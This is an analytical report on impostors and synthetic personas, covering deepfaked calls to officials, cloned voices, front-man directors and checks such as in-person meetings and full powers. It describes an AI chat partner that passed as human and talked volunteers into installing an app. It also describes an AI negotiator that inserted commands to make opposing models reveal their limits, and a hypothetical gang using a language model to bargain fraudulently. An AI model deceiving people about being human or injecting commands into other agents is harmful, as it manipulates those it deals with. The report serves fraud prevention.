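On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also gave the program higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007), though its lead on reliability could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). They sent it most of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener.

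The program made some serious mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name and introducing itself a second time, but people accepted excuses like being forgetful that day. A few suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human after all.

The gap in compliance is less impressive than it looks. The program recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs and may have put in less effort than a scammer with a quota. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can stop replying.

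When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but the volunteers may instead have noticed the signs earlier and had no reason to connect them with a machine. In that case, someone warned beforehand might do much better than these volunteers. However, both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

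### What kept the identities going, and what exposed them

| Identity | Who performed it | Known length of contact | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second false Le Drian | Men on phone and Skype calls | Up to five months | Police arrested them during a call |
| "Andrew M." | A worker in China and a host in Nashville | About 13 months, across at least four employers | An FBI search |
| KnowBe4's recruit | A man with a stolen identity and an altered photograph | Four video interviews | Malicious software on his laptop |
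| Romance personas | Teams of operators, with brief face swaps | Weeks or months | Often the victim's money ran out |
| False Hillmann | Unknown | Unknown | Projects contacted the real Hillmann |
| Gressel and colleagues' program | A language model | Seven days of text | The researchers revealed it |

The false identities that lasted gave their targets something they wanted. Employers received working code and lonely people received daily attention, so neither had much reason to investigate. A false executive who asks for €20 million offers nothing in return and has to get the money before anyone checks.

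The long-running impostors also avoided situations where they might fail. Romance scammers kept video calls short and rare. The IT workers chose remote jobs where employers could judge them mostly by their code, and paid real people to receive laptops and attend interviews. Dividing the work lets each person do only what they are good at, but it also creates witnesses and physical evidence. In October 2024, federal agents searched eight places in the Wangs' case and found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices.

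Of these identities, only the one in the Vidoc interview is known to have failed because someone noticed a fault in the face or voice. Contact with the real person or someone who knew him exposed the false Hillmann and confirmed Kıraç's suspicions about the false minister. A synthetic persona has no real counterpart to contact, so its makers would have to worry more about being exposed through bank accounts, addresses and devices.

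We know about these identities because somebody exposed them, so they are not a representative sample. The FBI stopped "Andrew M." after 13 months, and he might otherwise have continued for years. Other workers may have resigned without raising suspicion, so their employers had nothing to report. Failed attempts are also missing, such as an applicant whom a recruiter found odd and never called back. The known cases show that a false identity can last for a year, but not how many attempts last that long.

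## What have impersonators obtained from officials?

Impersonators have persuaded several mayors and a US senator to join video calls, and Russian intelligence has broken into thousands of messaging accounts by posing as technical support. No case below is known to have led to a contract, a licence or a policy decision. The known payments came from businesspeople who thought they were helping a government.

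### The false mayor of Kyiv

On 24 June 2022 Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, joined a video call with a man she took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Her spokesperson said the first 15 minutes were unremarkable, according to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022). The caller asked how many Ukrainian refugees Berlin had and how it was coping. Giffey became suspicious when he asked her to send young Ukrainian men back to the war, Human Rights Watch (2022) reports. During a break in the call, her office contacted the Ukrainian ambassador, who checked with Kyiv and confirmed the caller was a fake, according to Washington Examiner's *European mayors fooled by deepfake of Kyiv Mayor Vitali Klitschko*.

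The mayors of Madrid, Vienna, Budapest and Warsaw also spoke to someone posing as Kyiv's mayor, Klitschko. Digital Watch's *European mayors fooled into calls with fake Kyiv mayor* says Gergely Karácsony of Budapest ended his call after several strange and provocative questions. Michael Ludwig of Vienna suspected nothing and tweeted about the meeting. The tweet disappeared after the city announced that he seemed to be the victim of a serious cybercrime.

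Giffey's office said the call was apparently a deepfake, and Karácsony blamed "professional deepfake technology". Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that the German journalist Daniel Laufer disagreed. He had compared published images of the call with an earlier, real interview with Klitschko and found that the frames matched. Software that generated a new face would have changed the frames, so the impostors had probably cut up the interview and played pieces of it into the call.

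An interpreter may have helped the impersonator use a recording to hold a 15-minute conversation. The real Klitschko said afterwards that he didn't need a translator, according to a post that Fortune reproduces, which suggests that the impersonator had used one. If so, the mayors would have expected pauses and had little reason to watch the fake Klitschko's lips while the interpreter spoke.

Laufer worked from still images, so he couldn't rule out that the mouth was altered between them. But his explanation accounts for the matching frames, which a deepfake doesn't explain.

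The correction matters because people still cite the calls as early proof that live deepfakes worked. ITPro's *Real-time deepfakes are becoming a serious threat* opens with Giffey's call and concludes that the technology can now work in real time. If Laufer is right, the calls show only that an impostor could get a mayor's attention in 2022 with old footage. In that case, a detector that looks for generated faces would have missed the deception because the face was real, but asking the caller to wave could have exposed it.

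Human Rights Watch reports that two Russian comedians claimed to be behind the calls. If their claim is true, they probably wanted an embarrassing recording more than a change in refugee policy, and they needed only one conversation to get it.

### Senator Cardin's call

On 19 September 2024, someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba emailed the office of Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, to ask for a Zoom call, according to *Deepfake Ukrainian diplomat targeted US senator on Zoom call* (Cluley, 2024). Kuleba had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. The timing suited an impostor because nobody would expect a former minister to write from a ministry address.

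On the call, the man looked and sounded like Kuleba. GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle* reports that he asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, along with other politically charged questions about the coming US election. The Senate's security office thought he was probably trying to get Cardin to comment on a candidate. Cardin ended the call and reported it to State Department officials, who told him it was a deepfake. Punchbowl News, which broke the story, reported that the FBI opened an investigation.

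Cardin said he hung up after it became clear "immediately" that the man was not who he claimed to be, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024). But the caller had already asked several questions, and the published accounts don't say how Cardin answered. A senior senator's remark about missiles or a candidate could have been useful propaganda six weeks before an election, even if it changed no policy.

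The evidence for a deepfake is stronger here than in the Klitschko case but still incomplete. The security office told staff that the attempt stood out for its "technical sophistication and believability", while Stars and Stripes (2024), which carried The Washington Post's report, says only that the caller was "probably" using a deepfake. Contacting the real Kuleba would have proved that someone had impersonated him, but not how. The caller also asked the questions, which is easier to fake than answering them, because a recording can ask about missiles and leave a gap for the reply.

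### Marco Rubio's cloned voice

In mid-June 2025 an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The name looks like an official email address, but Signal lets users choose any display name. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes a cable according to which the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left at least two of them voicemails in a clone of Rubio's voice, and so did not have to fake the voice live, and sent another an invitation to talk on Signal. The department warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July, Fortune (2025) reports.

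As reported in Reuters' *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025), the cable describes only attempts, though the headline implies that the messages worked. Goldman (2025) wrote a week later that there was no public evidence that the messages had fooled any recipients. The State Department saw no direct threat to its own systems, but warned that any outsiders the impostor had compromised could expose information.

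### What the official warnings describe

The Rubio messages were part of a wider pattern. In May 2025, a month before the Rubio account was created, the FBI warned that impostors were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impostors built some rapport and then sent a link, supposedly to continue on another app, that gave them access to the target's account. In June, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) advised recipients to check such messages through a channel they had already confirmed.

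The FBI's December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), describes in more detail what the impostors wanted. They opened with a subject the target knew well and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app. There they might ask about negotiations on trade and security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or say that a company was considering the target for its board. Some asked for a copy of a passport, a wire transfer, or an authentication code that would give them the target's contact list.

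Other impersonators asked for an introduction to someone the target knew. An introduction may help them more than a good voice clone, because the next person hears the story from a real colleague who believes it. This happened at Fideuram, where the chairman believed the story and told the finance director to pay.

The FBI doesn't say how many targets complied. Its first alert dated the campaign from April 2025, but its December update moved the start back to 2023, so impostors had been posing as officials for about two years longer than the FBI first reported.

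Russian intelligence officers have had more success without imitating anyone's face or voice. They pose as a messaging app's automated support service and ask users for a verification code or PIN. By March 2026 they had got into thousands of accounts worldwide, according to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The targets included current and former US officials, military personnel and journalists, but the agencies did not say how many of the accounts belonged to officials. The campaign was still running in June, and by then the attackers were also asking for the keys to users' backups, which let them read old messages (FBI and CISA, *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications*, 2026).

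Someone who controls a minister's real account can message the minister's colleagues without a deepfake. The message arrives in an existing conversation, so a colleague who replies there to check it reaches the impostor. A phone call to a number already on file would usually still reach the minister.

The largest official figure is for scams in which callers posed as officials rather than targeted them. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of the callers threatened members of the public with arrest. Some used AI to appear as officials on video calls, but the alert gives no separate figure for them. Before the US midterm elections, scammers also cloned candidates' voices to steal money and voters' data, according to *Scammers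 clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026).

### Using an official's name on businesspeople

Criminals who want money can get it faster from a rich individual than from a ministry. In early February 2025, someone imitating the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, contacted several of the country's best-known business leaders. Someone posing as a general then asked for a large transfer to ransom journalists held in the Middle East. The story was believable because Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala only weeks before, as Gulf News' *Suspects identified in Italy minister fake voice scam* reports. It also resembled the story told by the person who impersonated the French minister Jean-Yves Le Drian.

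The targets included Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada and Diego Della Valle of Tod's. Only Massimo Moratti, an oil executive and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is known to have paid. He made two transfers totalling almost €1 million and expected to get the money back, according to Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that the fraudsters allegedly asked him for another million.

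Crosetto raised the alarm after learning that people posing as him and a general had contacted a businessman. Prosecutors in Milan found the money in a Dutch account and froze it about a week after Moratti paid, according to LaPresse (2025). They were investigating two Dutch suspects.

A fraud in Singapore in May 2026 used documents as well as impersonation. Someone using a photograph of the secretary to the cabinet invited a businessman on WhatsApp to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The businessman then received an email request for urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz, along with a letter of guarantee, apparently signed by Wong, that promised repayment within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement, attended a Zoom call and sent at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) in several transfers. He discovered the fraud on 14 May, when he contacted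 the real secretary to the cabinet, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

Police had warned of such invitations on 6 May, and more cases had emerged since. The fraudsters seemed to choose business professionals who had dealt with officials before and so would be less surprised to hear from one.

Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, calls the meeting "an entire fabricated summit". It appeared to include Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. Police later obtained the footage and found signs that it was prerecorded (Singapore Police Force, *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials*, 2026). The speakers' lips didn't match their words, and all the speech came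 through one account. But someone introduced the victim to the meeting, and the false Wong acknowledged his attendance in the closing remarks. The fraudsters must have prepared that part for him, which made the recording seem live. A false lawyer then contacted the victim about the money.

Of these cases, this one came closest to a signed commitment, but it bound nobody in government because only the victim's signature was genuine.

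### Did any official make a decision for an impostor?

No published account of these cases describes an impersonator obtaining a contract, a licence or a change of policy. One explanation is that institutional checks stop such attempts. A mayor of Berlin can't send refugees back to Ukraine on her own, and a senator can't authorise a missile strike. A government contract normally needs approval from lawyers and budget staff who never met the caller. Giffey's office could also ask an ambassador while the call was still going on, an option few accounts clerks have.

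However, most of these impostors never tested that filter. The false Klitschko and Kuleba seem to have wanted quotable remarks, and the impostors the FBI warned about wanted information, money or access. None is known to have presented an official with a draft agreement. The false Le Drian's attempt to get Tunisia to pay for helicopters comes closest, and Tunisia is not among the victims known to have paid. Officials' record of refusing false contracts therefore looks good partly because they have been offered so few.

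The other explanation is that successes stay hidden. Ludwig would have kept believing he had met Klitschko if nobody had told him otherwise. Giffey, Karácsony and Cardin became suspicious because of what the caller asked, so they might not have noticed an impostor who asked only ordinary questions. A company that sends €20 million to a stranger eventually notices that the money is missing, but nothing goes missing when an official describes a negotiating position. Governments may also keep a discovered deception secret for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

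Secrecy explains the lack of reports of leaked information better than the lack of reports of contracts, because contracts and licences are harder to hide. A contract leaves documents and eventually requires a delivery or payment, and a licence has a holder whom others can look up. Influence on policy falls in between, since an official might pick up an argument from a fake call and repeat it for years as his own.

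If each decision won by an impostor had a one in five chance of becoming public, the chance that none of 20 such decisions became public would be 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. With five decisions, it would be about 33%. The one in five is a guess, but on that assumption the lack of public cases makes dozens of hidden successes unlikely, though a handful are quite possible.

The published accounts also describe single calls or short exchanges of messages. None mentions an impostor meeting the same official by video a second time, so the accounts are little help in predicting how a ministry would treat an impostor who came back a month later with a draft agreement.

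## What does a demand to meet in person stop?

A demand to meet in person stops an impostor who can appear only on a screen, and it makes a well-known person much harder to imitate. It is weaker against an invented person, because whoever created him can hire a stand-in to attend. Meeting someone also doesn't prove that the organisation he claims to represent exists. In 2023, people claiming to represent a country that doesn't exist signed an agreement with a Paraguayan official.

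### What a meeting adds to a video call

At a meeting in person, an official can compare the visitor with photographs or bring in somebody who knows the person he claims to be. On a video call, an impostor can blame a bad connection and leave if someone unexpected joins, which is harder to do face to face. The official can also handle the visitor's passport and run it through a reader, rather than relying on a picture of it.

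Police can arrest an impostor who turns up to sign a contract, without needing the extraditions that are delaying the $129 million case in New York.

Meetings also take time. If the group accused in that case had needed to visit 2,000 of its alleged targets at $5,000 a visit, it would have spent $10 million, which a fraud that size could cover. But one person making one visit a day would have needed more than five years, and the scheme allegedly lasted about a year and a half. Hiring more people would have saved time but created more witnesses. A demand to meet therefore does the most damage to frauds that depend on approaching many targets, while a trip would be a minor expense for a gang working on a single €20 million deal.

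### Which steps in a large deal involve a meeting?

Companies traditionally met at several points in a deal, and most of those meetings now have a remote substitute.

| Step | What a meeting adds | Common remote substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a company bank account | Staff compare the customer with a passport | A liveness check and a picture of the passport |
| Notarising a signature | A notary watches the person sign | A video call with the notary |
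| Visiting the site | The buyer sees whether the business operates | Photographs or a video tour |
| Inspecting documents | The buyer handles the originals | Scans in an online data room |
| Signing | Each side sees who signs for the other | Electronic signatures or scanned pages |

A notary is a public official or licensed person who checks a signer's identity. Some deals are invalid without one. In Germany, for example, the sale of shares in an ordinary private company needs a notarial deed. But a party can usually send someone else with a power of attorney, and the notary doesn't vouch for the business being sold.

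The site visit is probably the hardest step to fake. Fraudsters can hire a man with a genuine passport for little money, while a working factory with staff and customers would be expensive. But many deals, such as the purchase of a patent or a holding company, have no site worth visiting.

### How does a company prove that someone can sign for it?

A passport identifies the person at the meeting but doesn't show whether they can commit the company to a deal. The other side therefore asks for a registry extract, an official copy of the company's register entry that shows the company exists and usually names its directors. It also asks for a board resolution, the written decision that approves the deal and names who may sign. Banks and careful buyers then look for the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company.

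Each document is only as reliable as the checks behind it. *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a World Bank study of how corrupt people hide assets, found that registries almost exclusively logged what companies sent them, without verifying it. Of the 40 jurisdictions it reviewed, only Jersey required a government body to record the beneficial owner. Several countries have since introduced registers of true owners, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Anyone can type a board resolution, which is a private document, so the recipient needs to compare its signatures with the registered directors and call the company on a number found independently.

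These checks work well against someone who falsely claims to represent a real company, because the company can deny it, but badly against a shell company, which has no real business of its own. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2021), a review of 106 cases by two international bodies that fight money laundering, identifies shell companies as a key feature of schemes to hide who owns a company. If a stand-in is the registered director of a shell company, the extract names him, he signs the resolution himself and his passport matches both, because the same people arranged all the papers.

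### Full powers

Governments can verify a representative's authority through "full powers", a document in which a state's competent authority names the person who may negotiate or sign a treaty for it. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a person represents a state if he produces full powers, or if the states' practice or other circumstances show that the states meant to do without the document. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the convention, called full powers the "fundamental safeguard" of a representative's authority, but noted that states more often than not dispensed with them for treaties in simplified form.

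Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need full powers. An ambassador can agree on the text of a treaty with the host country without them, but can't normally commit the state to it. The exemption is a problem when software can copy a voice, because it covers the people an impostor would most want to impersonate. A foreign minister's spoken word can also be binding. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, had given a Danish diplomat.

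A voice clone can't create an obligation like that, because Article 8 denies legal effect to anything done by a person who doesn't represent the state under Article 7, unless the state later confirms it. The Commission gave real examples, none involving an impostor. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the naming of cheeses on behalf of both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorised him. The convention still required ratification, a separate act of approval, and the states later ratified it. Article 8 protects the state that the impostor claims to represent, but it doesn't return any money or secrets that the other government has already handed over.

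For treaties that the UN keeps, the document must name the treaty and the signer, give a date and place, and be signed by one of the three exempt office-holders. The United Nations' *Procedural Information Letter from the Legal Counsel* (2025) asks governments to submit the document for verification well in advance. Anyone can copy the few lines of the United Nations' *Model Instrument of Full Powers*, so the protection comes mainly from having time to ask the government whether it issued the document.

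Full powers apply only to treaties. When a ministry signs a contract with an investor's company, national law decides who may sign for the ministry, and the company relies on its commercial register extract and board resolution to show who may sign for it.

### Have in-person interviews kept impostors out?

Employers have also turned to in-person meetings to guard against fake job applicants. Google, Cisco and McKinsey had brought back face-to-face interviews for part of their hiring by August 2025, according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025). McKinsey asks hiring managers to arrange at least one in-person meeting, and Google requires at least one in-person round, according to Shibu's *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (2025).

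Employers who asked to interview applicants in person were partly worried about impersonation, but mostly about applicants reading out a chatbot's answers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the aim was to make sure "the fundamentals are there". SHRM's *Quick Hits August 25*, a bulletin from the American association for human resources managers, mentions impersonation scams alongside cheating.

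None of the three companies appears to have published figures on how many impostors the change stopped. The closest figure is an estimate from Coda Search/Staffing, a Dallas recruitment firm, that in-person interview requests among its clients rose from 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. That shows how popular in-person interviews have become, but not whether they stop impostors. Recruiters were still adding identity checks in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026).

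A demand to meet in person very likely stops some fraud, because a programmer in China can't attend an interview in Dallas under a stolen American name. He could pay an American to go, as North Korean workers already pay Americans to host their laptops. But his face wouldn't match the interviewee's on the first team call, unless he used a live face swap to look like the person he had sent. Imitating a paid accomplice would be easier than imitating an executive, because the accomplice can record as much footage as the software needs.

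### Impostors who came to the table

In 2010 a man claiming to be Akhtar Mohammad Mansour, the Taliban's second-in-command, attended peace talks with Afghan officials. He was flown to Kabul on British military aircraft, according to The National's *Afghanistan negotiated with Taliban impostor*. He reportedly met President Hamid Karzai, though Karzai denied it (The Express Tribune, *Karzai denies having met "fake" Taliban leader*, 2010). At a third meeting, in Kandahar, a man who had known Mansour years earlier told officials that the visitor didn't look like him, New Statesman (2010) reports. Two Afghan officials came to believe the visitor was a shopkeeper from Pakistan.

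The meetings did help to expose the impostor, because officials could then show his face to people who knew Mansour. But officials could have done that after the first meeting. American officials said they had doubted him from the beginning, according to Dawn, but the talks continued. The check also relied on Mansour being a real person whom others could recognise, so it would not have exposed someone posing as an invented commander.

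For a few months in 2023, two men in orange costumes visited public offices in Paraguay on behalf of the "United States of Kailasa", according to MercoPress' *Paraguayan official signs cooperation deal with non-existent country* (2023). A fugitive Indian guru known as Nithyananda had invented the country. Arnaldo Chamorro, chief of staff at the agriculture ministry, listened to their proposals and signed a memorandum with them. He said they also met the minister. DW's *Paraguay official ousted amid deal with non-existent country* (2023) reports that the memorandum, on ministry letterhead with an official seal, envisaged diplomatic relations and Paraguayan support for Kailasa's entry into the United Nations.

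Chamorro lost his job, and the ministry said the memorandum could not bind Paraguay. The memorandum may still have been useful to Kailasa, which publishes such agreements online and can show them to other officials. The US city of Newark had also signed a sister city agreement with Kailasa and later apologised.

Kailasa's delegates then went to Bolivia, where in late 2024 they signed 1,000-year leases, renewable forever, with leaders of three Indigenous peoples, according to Mongabay's *Bolivia expels members of fake nation Kailasa over Indigenous land lease scandal* (2025). One lease covered more than 390,000 hectares for $28,107 a year, about seven cents a hectare. Nithyananda's whereabouts were unknown throughout, and he appeared to followers in online videos.

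Meeting the delegates didn't reveal the deception, because they were real people and only their country was false. A few minutes of research did reveal it, when the mayor of San Rafael looked into the supposed state of Kailasa after a woman kept calling him and concluded that it was a scam. Physical presence helped later, when Bolivia found and expelled 20 people connected with Kailasa, but their leader was not among them.

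### What does a stand-in cost?

The Kailasa delegates seem to have been followers of Nithyananda, so they had a reason to be loyal. Criminal gangs usually have to pay people, but they can pay very little. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes a Facebook post offering British people £450 a time, up to four times, for what turned out to be fronting companies. One woman was a director of a series of these companies, usually for a few months each. The British tax authority had restricted certain tax incentives to companies with UK directors, so the fraudsters hired some, which made the fraud slightly more expensive but didn't stop it.

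The greater risk for the fraudster is that a stand-in can talk. An Australian woman, Ms Baker, signed half a dozen papers for a man who then took her outside and checked her for a recording device, according to InDaily Queensland's *Revealed* (2020). He evidently thought she might betray him, and she later told her story to journalists. However, ABC News' *The multi-million-dollar 'dummy director' scam using vulnerable Australians* found dozens of dummy directors at almost 200 companies, going back more than 15 years. Many stand-ins evidently keep quiet for a long time, or never know enough to be worried.

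More than two thirds of the 150 large corruption cases in *The Puppet Masters* involved someone fronting for the real owner. Investigators told the World Bank that informal front men usually confess and cooperate once the police pursue them. That may overstate the risk that front men pose to a gang, because investigators know most about cases where somebody talked.

Professional nominees, who lend their names to companies for a fee, are harder to use as witnesses. They expect to know little about their clients. An investigation described in the South China Morning Post's *Revealed* connected 28 of them to more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Signatures for Sale*, call nominee arrangements an underappreciated weakness in efforts to identify companies' owners.

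The gang will find it harder to choose a stand-in if he has to negotiate. A stand-in who knows nothing about the scheme can't reveal much to the police, but he can't answer a question about the financing either, and one who can answer has to know enough to be a dangerous witness. The gang could present the stand-in as a junior representative who must refer everything to an absent principal, as real agents often do. An honest lawyer could play that part without knowing that the client was invented. An official can make this harder by insisting on meeting the decision-maker more than once and asking about earlier conversations.

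### Checks that have moved online

Fraudsters don't need a stand-in if nobody asks to meet in person. Most US states now let notaries notarize documents by video. A 2019 EU law requires member states to let people form at least some types of company entirely online, although officials can demand a visit if they suspect a false identity.

It was easy to set up a company remotely even before these changes. In an experiment published in 2012, researchers posed as 21 invented people and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that set up companies, according to EGAP's *Brief 14*. IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* reports that in 48% of replies the firm did not ask for certified identity documents, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents.

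Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, later used real shell companies to ask banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies looked like obvious risks for corruption or terrorist financing and others looked harmless, but banks barely distinguished between them. These were only email replies, and a bank might have asked more questions before opening an account. But the World Bank describes one test in which a Nevada company did obtain an online account at a major US bank, at a total cost of $3,695. Neither the bank nor the firm that formed the company asked for more than a scan of a driving licence, which showed an old address.

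Britain has since begun to verify company directors' identities. Before the change, Tax Policy Associates predicted that it would make invented directors much rarer and stand-ins more common, because a stand-in has genuine documents. This fits what happened when the tax authority required UK directors.

### When officials don't want to know

A meeting protects a ministry only if the person who attends wants to learn the truth. An official who expects a bribe or a share of the profits has a reason to accept a poor copy of a board resolution and skip the site visit. A stand-in may even suit him, since he will have someone else to blame.

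Offices with weak checks can produce the same result without corruption. Paraguay's agriculture ministry blamed "procedural errors" for the Kailasa memorandum. Its chief of staff could use the letterhead and seal without anyone asking the foreign ministry whether the country existed. In Bolivia, a mayor accused "bad leaders" of exchanging land for money, while one leader who had signed said that Kailasa had tricked them. Either way, the people making the decision had been offered something. Meeting an official from another department who has nothing to gain from the deal would be more useful than meeting the same official again.

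### What it costs honest parties

Requiring people to appear in person can cause long delays. When Covid closed United Nations offices, states could email scanned ratifications but had to wait to sign, because the UN could not handle new signatures remotely, according to CTI's *Covid-19*, a notice to governments about the convention against torture.

Travel costs fall most heavily on small and distant bidders. Suppose a ministry wants three meetings, and a foreign company sends two people each time at $3,000 per person. That is $18,000 per bid. If the company wins one bid in ten, it spends $180,000 on meetings for each contract it wins. This is 0.9% of a $20 million contract but 18% of a $1 million one, so a small company might not bid. Some honest bidders will also have trouble getting visas.

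The ministry can avoid most of this by holding early talks on video and requiring a meeting only from the bidder it intends to choose, before it signs anything or hands over confidential information. It could also pay for its own staff to travel to the bidder's offices, where they could check whether the offices exist.

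## Could a synthetic persona sustain negotiations with officials?

No public account describes a synthetic persona negotiating with officials over many meetings. With late-2026 software, the video calls may be the easier part. The persona would be more likely to fail when someone outside the calls checked its past, its money or the person who signs for it.

In a hypothetical case, criminals invent the head of an investment company to seek a concession, a contract that lets a company run a port or a mine for a fixed term in return for investment and payments to the state. The persona meets ministry officials by video 20 times over ten months. The criminals may never intend to run either. With a signed concession, or even a letter promising exclusive talks, they could raise money from real investors or collect deposits from contractors.

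### What would the false investor need?

| Need | How a gang might supply it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A steady face and voice | A live face swap or an avatar | A visible fault, or recordings that don't match |
| Memory of earlier talks | Transcripts of every call | The ministry's own minutes |
| Bargaining skill | A human operator or a language model | A technical question he can't answer |
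| A past that officials can check | An old company, a website, paid referees | A call to a port he claims to have run |
| Money or goods | Stolen or borrowed funds | A bank that asks where the money came from |
| Someone to sign | A stand-in or a lawyer with a power of attorney | A police interview with the signer |

Software or a skilled operator can supply a persona's face, keep track of earlier conversations and bargain with officials. Better software helps much less with establishing the persona's past, providing money or producing a valid signature, because these depend on registries, banks and other people.

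### Imitate a real executive or invent one?

Fraudsters who impersonate a real executive can borrow his reputation and copy plenty of existing footage, and officials can read about the ports his company runs. But the officials, or anyone else who hears about the talks, can also phone his head office. Fraudsters may keep an accounts clerk quiet for a week, but a ministry negotiating over a port has to involve lawyers and the treasury. If word had a 20% chance of reaching the real executive each month, the impersonation would have only about an 11% chance of lasting ten months (0.8 to the power of 10). The 20% is a guess, but the impersonation of Patrick Hillmann was exposed in roughly this way, when people thanked him for meetings he had never attended.

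An invented investor has no real head office that could deny knowing him, and any phone number he gives leads back to the gang. But officials also have no reason to trust him with a port. A man who claims 20 years in shipping should appear in other people's records, such as loans, lawsuits and conference photographs. A gang can build a website in a day and might buy a dormant company with an old registration date, but it can't easily add him to those records.

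For a fraud that has to last for months, inventing a person therefore works better than imitating a real one, which suits frauds that end within days. A gang could also invent a junior director of a real company, but a single call to that company would expose him.

### Could a language model do the bargaining?

A human operator using a face swap could handle all 20 meetings, and a gang seeking one large concession could afford to pay the operator. A language model would be more useful to a gang that wanted to approach many ministries in several languages, or that had nobody who could negotiate.

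*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, all built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The negotiators bargained with each other over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The final count was more than 180,000 negotiations (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). Warm negotiators reached agreement more often, while dominant ones got more out of the deals they reached. The overall winner worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations.

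Another entry claimed the most value by inserting commands into the conversation that made its opponents reveal their limits. This tactic wouldn't work on a human official, but it might work on a ministry that used a language model to draft its replies.

Each negotiation in the competition was a single encounter. Most were between AI negotiators, although 259 people also completed 1,550 negotiations against them. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. A ministry with only one bidder for its port might therefore put up with an evasive investor.

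More recent experiments also suggest that models bargain competently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models in games with more than two players. The two groups made similar total gains, though the models' offers were more conservative. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve them. In a parallel test, a stronger model sold the same items for an average of $3.64 more than a weaker one, against a median price of $12. The people with the weaker model didn't notice they had done worse.

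Negotiating a port concession is far more complicated than negotiating the sale of a used bicycle, because the two sides have to settle royalties, dredging, customs and what happens if either breaks the contract. None of these experiments tested a negotiation that complex, although current models are much stronger than the ones used. Bargaining skill may also matter less to a fraudster than to an honest investor, because a gang that never intends to pay royalties can accept almost any rate, as long as it doesn't agree so quickly that the officials become suspicious.

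### Would it stay the same person for ten months?

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) argue in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that AI agents keep to an assigned personality better than people do, because fatigue and hostile opponents affect them less. The article proposes a research method, reports no new experiment, and lists repeated encounters among the questions still to study.

The experimental evidence is less favourable. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with an assigned personality kept describing themselves the same way, but showed less of that personality as a conversation went on. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from several companies drifted early in long programming sessions. In its example, a model that had denied having preferences began to state them. That change would do little harm to an investor's credibility.

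Paul, an always-on personal assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a more serious failure in February 2026. It began to refer to Paul as someone else and said it could not message its user on Discord, even though they were using Discord at the time. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the fault to the surrounding software, which supplied the description of Paul when a session started but not when it resumed.

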